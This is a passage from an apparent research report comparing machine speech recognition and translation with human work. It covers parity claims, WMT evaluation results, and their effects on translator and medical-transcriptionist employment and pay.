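IBM also pointed out a flaw in the Switchboard test. Of its 40 speakers, 36 also appear in the recordings used to train the systems, some in as many as eight conversations. The training recordings were also mostly calls between strangers, which helps explain why machines did so much worse on CallHome.

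In August 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's best human transcriber. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), also from Microsoft, found that machines and human transcribers mostly made the same kinds of mistakes. The main exception was that the machine confused "uh", a hesitation, with "uh-huh", which means yes. The word error rate counts this as one wrong word, but it could change a witness's answer in testimony.

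Later systems went well past these results. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) corrected mistakes in the official transcripts and changed the scoring rules. With these changes, the best research system had an error rate of 2.3%, lower than that of commercial human transcription. Jurafsky and Martin's list of recent error rates still has figures identical to Microsoft's from 2016 for both sets of calls, so it probably understates how accurate newer systems are on them.

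### Other speakers, distant microphones and invented sentences

Commercial recognizers did much worse on voices and settings unlike those in the Switchboard test. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said the same phrases, so the researchers attributed it to how the systems modeled sound. Even the rate for white speakers was more than three times what Microsoft and IBM had reported on Switchboard, although their commercial products may not have matched their best laboratory systems.

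Speech recognizers also did worse when speakers were far from the microphone. In 2018 the baseline system for a contest on transcribing dinner party recordings got about 81% of the words wrong from distant microphones. By around 2024 good systems still got about one word in four wrong on similar recordings. When OpenAI tested its Whisper recognizer on meetings in 2022, the error rate was about twice as high with a single distant microphone as with headsets.

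Whisper also introduced a type of error that older recognizers rarely made. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. The word error rate is barely affected by this problem. If 1,000 recordings average 20 words each and ten of them gain an invented ten-word sentence, the 100 extra words raise the error rate by only half a percentage point.

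Some of the newest evidence about these weaknesses comes from WMT, the annual machine translation contest whose 2020 entries Freitag's group had professionals rescore. For the 2025 contest, the organizers used a 2023 version of Whisper to transcribe YouTube clips, each 30 to 50 seconds long. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper sometimes invented text or left out punctuation, so the organizers used an older version for those clips. Entrants could work from the video as well as the transcript, but speech was usually the hardest material, probably because of recognition errors. The best system for Estonian scored 71 out of 100 on speech and 83 on news, and the best for Russian scored 77 and 84.

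Machines still had this trouble in 2026. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper by one of that year's WMT entrants, analyzes the human scores that WMT released. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on documents with video or screenshots. People who translated without machine help scored 83.4 on spoken documents and 83.8 on everything else, so working from speech hardly affected their scores. The comparison is rough, because WMT had human translations for only some languages and a screenshot of a social media post poses different problems from a recording.

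### Microsoft's Chinese-English claim

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined human parity in two ways. In the ordinary sense, a machine reaches parity when a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human's. For measurement, they counted a machine as having reached parity if there was no statistically significant difference between its scores and those of human translations on the same test set.

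Microsoft tested its system on the Chinese news from the 2017 WMT contest. Bilingual raters, who were not professional translators, scored each translated sentence on its own against the Chinese original. The system scored as well as professional translations and significantly better than translations by non-professional crowd workers. Microsoft published its data, and two groups used it to check the result within months.

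Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) thought the raters should see whole articles, because a sentence can be correct on its own but wrong in context, for example if it gives a company a different name from the one in the previous sentence. They asked professional translators which of two translations better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, and the answer depended on how much text the translators saw.

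| What the professionals saw | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) describes a different problem. About half of the "Chinese" sentences came from English articles that translators had put into Chinese for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the machine was translating these sentences back into their original language. When the researchers kept only sentences that Chinese journalists had written, people preferred the human translations. Professional translators also agreed with each other more often than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

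Members of both groups later combined their evidence in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They found that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than Microsoft's. Their recommendations included using professional raters, evaluating whole documents, choosing texts originally written in the source language, and judging fluency as well as accuracy.

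These objections concerned the test, so they left open how long machines would remain at a disadvantage. The critics also used translations from 2018, when leading systems still translated one sentence at a time. In the 2025 contest, GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the documents in one pass and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 95% that way, which gave them context that earlier systems lacked.

### The same contest under harder conditions

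WMT gradually adopted most of the critics' recommendations. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tracked where human translations ranked among the entries when annotators marked errors in detail. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year the human version ranked second of 15 entries from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and the two human versions into German ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

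*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) still had "MT is Not Solved Yet" in its subtitle. The organizers of the 2025 task used texts originally written in the source language and presented them as documents. For news, speech and social media, they also selected the texts that a program had rated hardest to translate. Most of the raters were professional translators, linguists or experienced bilingual annotators. For most languages, they marked errors and then scored each passage, usually a paragraph or more, from 0 to 100.

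Fifteen of the 16 language pairs had a human translation. The human translation ranked first alone in five pairs and shared first place in one, English to Korean. In the other nine, at least one machine ranked above it.

| Translation direction, 2025 | Best machine | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
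| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Different raters scored each row, so scores can be compared reliably only within a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs.

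The last row shows that a system can tie with a human translator in a test and still translate badly. Systems asked for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, often produced Swahili instead. Kocmi and colleagues call the output "largely unusable", although the best system scored higher than the human translator. The four raters hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.17 on the passages they all scored, so the human translation may have been better than its score suggests.

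There are reasons to doubt some of the other machine wins. Different agencies supplied the human translations, and the organizers warn that these were checked less thoroughly than a sworn legal translation or a published book would be. The two people who judged English to Ukrainian covered about 200 source words a minute, although they had to read both texts and mark the errors. A single person judged all of the Czech-to-German entries.

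A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator rescored 40 documents in Serbian, partly because the official raters had missed obvious mistakes and marked correct passages as errors. Gemini still beat the human translation on both overall score and error rate, which supported the official result. The researcher considered slightly more of the human translation exceptionally idiomatic, 4.2% of its words against about 3.5% of Gemini's.

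Automatic scores are a poor substitute for these human judgments. An entry from Tencent, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first on automatic scores for every language pair but one, probably because its developers had trained it partly on similar scores. For Egyptian Arabic it ranked first on automatic scores, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the required Egyptian variety. *In the Blind* describes a similar failure in 2026, when a fluent Russian translation got the best automatic score even though the required language was Kazakh.

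The 2026 contest made the task harder again. WMT (2026) announced that entrants had to follow instructions about tone, terminology and file format, and that the 23 translation directions covered languages including Northern Sámi and two small languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. Many directions had no human translation to compare with, so nobody can test parity there.

In the 16 directions that *In the Blind* covers, people who translated from scratch had the highest average score of the 44 entries. Post-edited translations came second if each document counts equally and eighth if each passage does. This does not show that people led in every direction, because the human translations covered only six of the 16, and three of those were Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where people had won outright in 2025. The automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation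 Task* (2026) instead put the same post-edited translations first, with an average rank of 1.3, and the translations from scratch in the middle of the table, at 13.3.

### What a forecaster can infer from a parity claim

Under the definition Microsoft used for measurement, a system reaches parity when testers find no difference between its work and human work. A small test set, hurried raters or a weak human translation makes a difference harder to find, and so makes parity easier to announce. Before using a claim, a forecaster should ask who did the human work and how carefully, who judged it, and whether the test speakers or texts resembled the system's training data.

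If the answers are satisfactory, users will probably find the machine about as accurate on similar material as the kind of human work in the test. That is a good reason to expect narrow deployment soon where mistakes do little harm or someone checks the output. A parity claim is weak evidence about other languages, speakers or settings. The software in the Seattle hospital study, for instance, matched professionals in Spanish but fell far short of them in Somali. The claim is even weaker evidence about jobs, which depend on prices and customers as well as accuracy.

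The claims were early, and the dates allow a rough estimate of how early.

| Parity claim | Harder standard | When machines met it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard calls, October 2016 | IBM's best transcriber | August 2017 | 10 months |
| Chinese-English news, March 2018 | Professional raters who see whole documents | After the 2020 contest, by 2023 | 2 to 5 years |

The second end date is uncertain. In 2020, professional raters still scored the human translation above all eight machines. In 2023, the human translation ranked 12th of 16 entries, but annotators found errors in 87% of its segments, so it may have been a poor translation.

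Two cases are too few for a base rate, but they suggest adding a few years to the date of a parity claim, even for the language or type of speech it covers. Languages outside the claim need separate estimates. English-to-Icelandic translation is a censored case, because the best machine system was still ten points behind a human translator nine years after Google put its neural system into service.

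## What happened to translators, 2010 to 2026

By 2023 machines were outscoring human translators on some news tests, yet the United States had more jobs for interpreters and translators than in 2016. The number of jobs fell over the next two years. Headcounts are a late and imprecise measure of machine translation's effect on the occupation, because translators' daily work had changed several years earlier.

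### The American count

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, and translators, who work with written text, as one occupation. For 2016 it counted 68,200 jobs and forecast 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. The current edition of the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 jobs in 2025 and forecasts 75,400 by 2035.

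| Year | All jobs | Self-employed | Employees | Employees' median pay | Forecast for ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | 15,000 | 53,200 | $46,120 | 80,300 (up 18%) |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 25,100 | 53,200 | $57,090 | 80,100 (up 2%) |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 20,700 | 53,200 | $60,170 | 75,400 (up 2%) |

The bureau publishes the self-employed share as a whole percentage, so the third and fourth columns are accurate only to within about 400 jobs.

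The 2016 forecast was for the occupation to grow from 68,200 jobs to 80,300 by 2026. Steady growth would have meant about 76,700 jobs in 2023 and 79,100 in 2025. The actual count was above that path in 2023 but 5,200 below it in 2025.

The number of employees was almost identical in all three years, so the rise and fall came almost entirely from self-employed people. Agencies probably cut freelance assignments before they dismiss anyone, which would produce this pattern. But counts of self-employed people in such a small occupation are noisy, so some of the swing may be error.

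The total number of employees held steady, but employment changed within industries. Jobs in schools and colleges fell from about 14,100 in 2023 to 11,100 in 2025, while jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, which include translation agencies, rose from about 20,400 to 22,200. Schools need people to interpret at meetings with parents, so translation software is probably not the main reason for their cuts.

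The forecast also combines interpreters with translators, which limits what it can show about translators. The bureau expects more work for sign-language interpreters because deaf people increasingly make calls through an interpreter on video. If so, the combined count could hold steady for ten years while the number of people who translate documents fell substantially. The bureau also argues, using the same sentence in its 2025 and current editions, that computers cannot yet match human translators "in most cases". That is doubtful for the larger languages, since a machine ranked above the human translation in nine of 15 language pairs in the 2025 translation contest.

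Pay for employed interpreters and translators has grown more slowly than pay for other workers. Their median pay rose 30% between May 2016 and May 2025, while the median for all American workers rose 38%, from $37,040 to $50,980. Interpreters and translators earned 25% more than the typical worker in 2016 and 18% more in 2025. The latest year was especially weak, with a rise of 0.4% against 3.0% for all workers. These figures leave out the self-employed, who do much of the translating.

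### Jobs that never appeared

*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) estimates how many translators there would have been without machine translation, which a headcount can't show. It compares places where people used Google Translate a lot with places where they used it less, starting in 2010, when Google released the service as a phone app.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey divided the United States into 695 local labor markets and compared interest in Google Translate, measured from search data, with the employment of translators and interpreters in each. Employment did worse where interest was higher. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025) puts the effect at 0.7 percentage points less employment growth for each 1% increase in use, but it is a set of machine-made notes on the study and so a weak source for exact numbers. Frey estimates that the country added about 28,000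 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have.

The 28,000 are jobs that were never created, not jobs that people lost. If the bureau's count of 78,300 for 2023 is the right base, employment would have been about 106,300 without machine translation, so the technology left it about 26% lower than it would otherwise have been. The percentage is rough because the 28,000 estimate is based on employment data from a different survey.

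Comparing places can mislead when something else affects both software use and translators' jobs. Suppose a city's main employer moves its export department abroad. The city needs fewer translators, and the remaining staff, who now have no translator to ask, search for Google Translate more often. Searches rise and employment falls, although the software caused neither. Researchers deal with this by finding an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people in a place use the software but has no other connection to translators' jobs. They then use only the variation in software use that the instrument explains. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found a negative effect with this method too. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation where machine translation should have no effect, to check that the method doesn't find one everywhere.

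A second weakness affects the 28,000 figure more than the direction of the result. Comparing places shows how much worse those with heavy use did than those with light use. A national total also requires an assumption about what would have happened in a place with no use, and no such place exists. Translation is also easy to buy from a distance. If a firm in Denver stops using a freelancer in Chicago, the loss appears in Chicago's figures and the search in Denver's, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

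*Is Google Translate Replacing Translators*, a blog post from Wxrks, a company in the translation business, objects that individuals search for Google Translate to read web pages, whereas the large companies that buy most translation use long-term contracts with suppliers. If so, search data would not measure the decisions that create or remove jobs.

This is a fair criticism of the measure, and the traffic figures support it, since nearly everything Google translated in 2012 was text that nobody would have paid to have translated. But a measure unrelated to employers' behavior would normally show no relationship with employment. Wxrks would need to explain why employment did worse in the places where people searched more, even after the instrument and the placebo tests. One possibility is that firms in those places adopted other kinds of machine translation at the same time, which would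 make Google searches a proxy for the wider technology. The estimate would then be accurate for machine translation as a whole but not for Google's in particular.

The effect extended beyond people employed as translators. Frey reports that employers in areas with heavy use of machine translation advertised significantly fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The slowdown was milder in computing and engineering. Counts of translators miss the translation work replaced in other jobs, such as when a bank stops requiring Spanish for clerks.

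Frey also notes that American translation companies' revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is about 1% a year, less than consumer price inflation, so revenue probably shrank in real terms.

### Freelancers before and after ChatGPT

Online freelance marketplaces record each job, so researchers can count purchases there without relying on searches. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Yilmaz and colleagues, who used Google Translate's staggered rollout across language pairs. Purchases of routine translation fell by 13% to 20%.

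ChatGPT reached every language at once in November 2022, so *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared translators with freelancers in another field, construction design. It matched translators with designers who had similar records, for a sample of 2,276 workers, and used a method called difference-in-differences. If a typical translator went from ten jobs to eight while a typical designer went from ten to nine, the method would attribute one lost job to ChatGPT and the other to a platform-wide slowdown.

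By this method, the number of translation jobs each freelancer accepted fell by 9.0% on average after ChatGPT's release, and translation's share of the jobs they took fell by 5.7 percentage points. These estimates depend on the two groups otherwise following the same trend. A building slump, for example, would have made the translators' loss look smaller than it was.

The 9% is also based on a count of jobs, so it could understate the loss of paid hours. A client who used to buy a full translation and now buys a quick correction of ChatGPT's draft still appears as one job. On the other hand, people who hire through these platforms often want something cheap and low-risk, and they can switch to software in an afternoon. Courts and publishers probably moved more slowly.

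Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) reports that early in 2024 the language-learning company Duolingo used AI to replace translators who had worked on some of its less popular courses.

### Post-editing and the price of a word

Most translators who kept their work now do at least some of it by post-editing. In an early trial for ALPAC, translators were evenly split on whether post-editing was easier than translating. In the 1980 test of TAUM-AVIATION, it halved the human time, but the savings did not cover the cost of the computing.

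Computing costs then fell sharply, and the drafts improved. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) calls machine translation followed by human correction the industry's "de-facto standard". The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes post-editing as an ordinary part of a translator's job and reports that nearly all translators use software.

Post-editing probably lowers quality only a little, since human raters in the 2026 contest scored post-edited translations not far below those written from scratch.

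Post-editing pays less per word than human translation. Boing Boing's *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026) gives typical rates of $0.05 to $0.15 a word for post-editing and $0.15 to $0.30 for human translation. It also describes post-editing rates as 50% to 70% of the old ones, but comparing the low and high ends of the two ranges gives about 33% and 50%. The figures are also secondhand, with no sample or list of languages.

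What the lower rate does to a translator's income depends on how much faster she works.

| Post-editing rate, as a share of the old rate | Speed needed to earn the same per hour |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 33% | 3 times as fast |

A translator who produced 2,000 words a day at $0.20 a word earned $400. At $0.10 a word, she has to correct 4,000 words a day to earn as much, and she has to find customers for all of them. If post-editing halves her time per word, as the 1980 test suggested, she can do this in the same hours, but at any rate below $0.10 she earns less than before. On a technical text in a language the software handles badly, the machine draft may save her almost no time, but an agency may still pay the lower rate.

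Translators' pay came under pressure before ChatGPT. In 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out in *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (Understanding AI) that translators had been competing with neural networks for more than five years. The blog Chemjobber (2023) considered Lee's reporting broadly good news for employees but noted that their wages had stagnated for a decade.

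Some of the change is in how translators are managed. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes online platforms that seek to automate job allocation, project management and the evaluation of translators. The platforms also collect data from the work to improve the software. But the chapter describes a growing range of jobs for linguists who know the technology well. An agency might hire one to decide which texts need only a light check before delivery.

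### The European Commission and the International Monetary Fund

The European Commission has one of the world's largest translation departments and publishes its output, so it is a good place to see whether staff numbers fall when machine translation improves. The department had about 2,450 permanent staff in 2013, according to a Politico article quoted on a translators' forum in *Who killed the EU's translators?* (CafeTran Trainer, 2023). *Will AI Topple the European Tower of Babel*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, gives the number of pages for that year but describes the 2,450 as translators, although the figure includes managers and support staff. The later rows come from the Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) and *Key figures for 2025* (2026).

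| Year | Staff | Pages translated | Pages per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2,450 | 2.0 million | 820 |
| 2024 | 1,944 | 2.34 million | 1,210 |
| 2025 | 1,895 | 2.50 million | 1,320 |

Staff fell by 23% and output rose by 25%. The fall in staff may be slightly larger, because the 2013 figure covers only permanent staff and later figures cover all staff. The figure of 2.0 million pages may be too high, since TermCoord's *Translation in the European Union* (2013) gives 1.76 million for 2012.

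Machine translation is only one possible explanation for the rise in pages per person. Outside contractors translated 30% of the pages in 2024, which leaves about 840 for each member of staff. If contractors did none of the work in 2013, staff productivity hardly rose. The number of pages each staff member translated rose by almost half if contractors already did 30% then. The Commission could also have cut posts to save money, regardless of its software.

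POLITICO Europe's *EU gives more power to AI translation machines* (2023) offers direct evidence of some effect, linking machine translation to lower hiring of translators. It also reports that the Commission was about to publish machine-translated press releases without human oversight for the first time. This came 17 years after Google launched its statistical service and 46 years after METEO first did the same for weather bulletins. The Commission wanted to give journalists faster translations and the public more languages, so some of the machine translation was new work.

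Other public bodies and small businesses can use eTranslation, the European Commission's own machine translation program. It produced 19 million pages in 2017 and 890 million in 2025, about 356 times as many as the Commission's translation department. Almost none of that can have been work taken from the department's staff. The Commission lets its translators decide whether to use the machine's draft in their own work.

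Working conditions in the smaller departments seem to have worsened. The 2023 Politico article reported a significant rise in burnout among the Commission's translators. Paperjam reported that at the Translation Centre in Luxembourg, which serves the EU's agencies, 77% of translators surveyed called their workload unsustainable and 66% were thinking of leaving because of how the centre was managed. Several of its teams had shrunk to a fraction of their former size. Forecasters who look only for layoffs will miss reductions from voluntary departures, which can be just as large.

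At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), changes in translators' tasks are easier to document than changes in their number. An IMF advertisement for a French translator lists post-editing machine translations among the duties, along with revising freelancers' work and translating documents mostly without revision. Another, for the head of the language division, describes a "hybrid" service that combines staff, contractors and a worldwide pool of freelancers. Because work could move from staff to freelancers, a cut in staff translators would be poor evidence that machine translation had replaced them unless freelancers' hours or the IMF's spending on them also fell.

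### Rules that keep a person involved

The strictest American rule on machine translation requires human review in health programs that receive federal money. It applies when a text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted the rule in 2024, and it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026. The Somali machine translations in the Seattle hospital study show why someone might want such a rule.

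The rule does more to protect patients than to preserve translators' paid hours. A clinic that used to commission a full translation can meet the requirement with a machine draft and a review, which takes less paid time. The rule adds work only where a clinic would otherwise have given patients unreviewed machine output or no translation.

Lee interviewed Leon, who translates legal documents between English and Spanish. Some go to courts or government agencies that require an expert human translator's approval. Chemjobber's extract from Lee's article adds that errors in such documents can be expensive and that Leon has to understand the legal systems on both sides of the Atlantic. Her customers might therefore pay for a person even without the requirement. Most American states also require court interpreters to have a certificate, which no program can currently hold.

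European Union law requires new legislation to appear in all 24 official languages, and law-making accounted for 56% of the European Commission translation department's pages in 2024. This requirement guarantees demand for translation, but the department has met that demand with fewer staff.

### Dating the changes

Translators' tasks, jobs and pay changed at different times, and the evidence that machines caused these changes is much stronger for some than for others. The table measures time from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration and from Google's 2006 launch of free statistical translation.

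| Change | When | Years after 1954 | Years after 2006 | Evidence that machines caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks: post-editing becomes standard | By 2019 | At most 65 | At most 13 | Direct, since translators correct machine drafts |
| Jobs: US employment below its expected level | 2010 to 2023 | 56 to 69 | 4 to 17 | Good on direction, weaker on the 28,000 |
| Jobs: Commission cuts staff as pages rise | 2013 to 2025 | 59 to 71 | 7 to 19 | Partial, because of outsourcing and budgets |
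| Jobs: freelancers accept fewer translations | After November 2022 | At least 68 | At least 16 | Good, for one kind of customer |
| Jobs: total US count falls | 2023 to 2025 | 69 to 71 | 17 to 19 | Weak, because the count includes interpreters |
| Pay: US employees fall behind other workers | 2016 to 2025 | 62 to 71 | 10 to 19 | Weak, for the same reason |
| Pay: lower rates per word for post-editing | By January 2026 | At most 72 | At most 20 | Direct, but the figures are secondhand |

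A forecaster can date the start of replacement to the 2010s if it means fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. If it instead means an American job count below the 2016 level, the case is still censored, because the occupation had 5,700 more jobs in 2025 than in 2016.

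## What happened to transcriptionists, court reporters and call-center staff, 2000 to 2026

Medical transcriptionists turn doctors' dictation into written reports. More than half of their American jobs disappeared between 2010 and 2025, a much clearer loss than in the figures for translators. But speech recognition was only one cause, and court reporters, who do similar work, have lost far fewer jobs.

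### The decline in medical transcription

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) put the number of medical transcriptionists at 97,330. The later figures in the table come from the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and its editions for May 2005, May 2008, May 2011 and May 2022.

| Year | All employees | General hospitals | Doctors' offices | Business support companies |
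|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 99,160 | 39,140 | 34,480 | 11,890 |
| 2005 | 90,380 | 39,650 | 29,360 | 8,260 |
| 2008 | 86,200 | 36,110 | 23,960 | 13,380 |
| 2011 | 76,570 | 29,200 | 20,720 | 14,840 |
| 2022 | 48,680 | 5,540 | 16,390 | 12,150 |

Business support companies include the transcription firms that hospitals hire. Until 2008, most of the job losses were in doctors' offices. Hospitals then cut jobs much faster, and they accounted for 85% of the jobs lost between 2011 and 2022.

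These surveys leave out the self-employed. The bureau's occupational handbook includes them, so its figures are higher for the same period. Its 2012 edition of *Medical Transcriptionists* lists 95,100 jobs for 2010, and the current edition lists 42,000 for 2025, a fall of 56%. Median pay for transcriptionists fell from 97% of the median for all American workers in 2010 to 79% in 2025.

### The software types and the transcriptionist corrects

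Back-end speech recognition was a stage between transcriptionists typing everything and typing nothing. The doctor dictates as before, and a recognizer turns the recording into a draft. A transcriptionist corrects the draft while listening to the recording, and the doctor reviews and signs the result. In front-end speech recognition, the doctor dictates straight into the patient's record and corrects the text alone.

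By 2001, some medical transcriptionists were correcting drafts produced by speech recognition software. Shniper (2001), in *Medical transcriptionists*, described the practice as most common in radiology and pathology, where the vocabulary is more predictable. The early software made many errors. In a 2003 test on 206 pathology reports, cited in *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care*, IBM's ViaVoice got 93.6% of the text right, compared with 99.6% for human transcription.

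By 2007 an executive at Nuance, which sold speech recognition software, was calling it mainstream. Interviewed in *Gauging Transcription's Temperature* (Hess, 2007), he estimated that it could raise a transcriptionist's productivity by 50% to 150%, and pointed out that doubling productivity halves the number of people needed for a given volume of work. He expected manual transcription to end within a couple of years. Transcriptionists disputed the size of the gain. Jill Devrick, a past president of their professional association who worked for a software vendor, wrote in 3M Health Information Systems' *Twenty Years of Transcription* that the gain was not necessarily proven, and that people who already typed more than 100 words a minute gained little. Employers nevertheless paid less for correcting a line of the software's output than for typing one, as agencies later did for post-editing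 machine translations.

The best evidence on what transcriptionists contributed comes from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They took 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at hospitals in Massachusetts and Colorado, and made their own careful transcript of each recording. They compared this transcript with the software's draft, the transcriptionist's corrected version and the note the doctor signed. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

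| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 209 of 217 | 138 of 217 | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 129 of 217 | 32 of 217 | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 92 of 217 | 17 of 217 | 21 |

In one draft the software replaced Rapamune with verapamil, a different drug, at the same dose. In another it changed "the patient disagreed" to "the patient did agree".

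The doctors' own review removed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them. If doctors working without a transcriptionist also caught half, the 217 signed notes would have contained more than 230 such errors instead of 21. This estimate is likely too high, because doctors would probably catch a larger share of the cruder mistakes in a raw draft. But some doctors evidently did not read their notes at all, since 16 of the signed notes still contained the question marks and blanks that transcriptionists use for words they cannot make out.

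Zhou and colleagues studied one vendor's product, with recordings now ten years old, and newer recognizers are more accurate. Their figures explain why hospitals kept transcriptionists in 2016, but can't show how many transcriptionists hospitals need today.

### Offshoring and electronic records

Hospitals were also sending dictation to India and the Philippines. *Offshore medical transcribing becoming more common* (Elliott, 2009) reported a survey in which 43% of hospitals and clinics sent some transcription abroad in 2009, up from 35% a year earlier. Offshore companies charged an average of 13 cents a line, compared with 15 cents for American companies.

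The share of work sent abroad was much smaller than the share of hospitals that sent some. An official of the transcriptionists' association told Hess that 5% to 10% of outsourced work was going overseas in 2007, up from 3% to 4% in 2002. She also said business owners sent work abroad because they could not find enough transcriptionists at home. If she was right, offshoring explains little of the decline before 2007, though it may explain more of the later decline.

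Electronic records fit the timing of the hospital cuts better. In 2009 Congress passed a law that promoted them with incentive payments to hospitals. ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016), a brief from the federal office for health technology, reports that the share of hospitals with at least a basic system that included doctors' notes rose from 9% in 2008 to 28% in 2011 and 84% in 2015. A hospital counted if just one unit used each function, so hospital-wide use came later. Once doctors had a record they could type into, administrators could close the transcription department and ask doctors to write their own notes.

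Speech recognition and electronic records helped each other spread. The Nuance executive told Hess in 2007 that hospitals that bought electronic records usually kept paying for as much transcription as before, because few doctors used the records. Transcription fell where doctors could dictate into the record. He was selling front-end software, but the later figures are consistent with his account. MedCity News' *Is M\*Modal Ch 11 bankruptcy filing sign of increasing competition* (2014) cites a survey in which use of speech recognition more than doubled in four years, to 47% in 2013, when electronic records were spreading fastest.

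M\*Modal got 80% of its revenue from transcription and had customers at more than 3,800 hospitals, clinics and practices. Its revenue fell from about $453 million in 2012 to $411 million in 2013, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. Financier Worldwide's *M\*Modal seeks bankruptcy protection* (2014) attributes the pressure on its business to both speech software and electronic records. The company also had heavy debt from a $1.1 billion buyout, so the bankruptcy is weaker evidence of that pressure than the fall in revenue is.

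Software did not replace all of the transcription jobs that disappeared. Doctors who type notes or pick items from a menu have taken over part of the transcriptionist's job without extra pay, though their time costs more. Clay (2019), in *Medical Transcription — Is It Dead Yet?*, reported that dictation was picking up again as doctors grew tired of this work. However, she ran transcription operations for a company that would benefit from such a revival, and the employment figures show no recovery.

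### Forecasts of transcription jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics knew about speech recognition throughout, and still predicted too many jobs each time.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Rapid growth through 2008, with no significant loss to speech recognition | Employees fell 11% between 1999 and 2008 |
| 2012 | Growth from 95,100 jobs in 2010 to 100,700 in 2020 | 49,530 employees in May 2020, plus the self-employed |
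| For 2016 to 2026 | A 3% decline from 57,400, to about 55,700 | 42,000 by 2025 |
| For 2025 to 2035 | A 4% decline, to 40,200 | Not yet known |

The 2012 forecast was off by tens of thousands of jobs, even with a generous allowance for the self-employed. The bureau's economists correctly wrote that drafting software would make each transcriptionist far more productive, but they expected growth in medical tests and procedures to outweigh the effect on employment. They gave much less weight to the possibility that doctors would stop sending out dictation.

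The number of jobs fell by about 5.3% a year from 2010 to 2025. At that rate, about 24,000 would remain in 2035. The bureau's current forecast of 40,200 would require the decline almost to stop, even though the bureau expects software to let doctors document visits as they happen. The actual number will probably be lower than the forecast.

### Software that listens to the consultation

Dictation takes time after the patient has left, so some doctors pay a scribe to write the note during the visit. Many scribes listen remotely. Fortune (2020) describes a Dallas internist who paid a scribe in India $14 an hour and no longer had to finish 20 charts at the end of each day. One company that employed Indian doctors as scribes expected its scribing business to grow by 50% that year.

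Newer programs, usually called ambient scribes, do the same job. The software records the conversation, a recognizer transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note, leaving out the small talk. The doctor corrects and signs the note. Unlike with dictation, nobody has to compose the text aloud.

The measured time savings vary widely with the kind of study.

| Study | Comparison | Time saved on documentation |
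|---|---|---|
| Simulated primary care visits | With and without the software | 69% |
| 19 heavy users | Before and after | 29%, or 1.8 minutes a visit |
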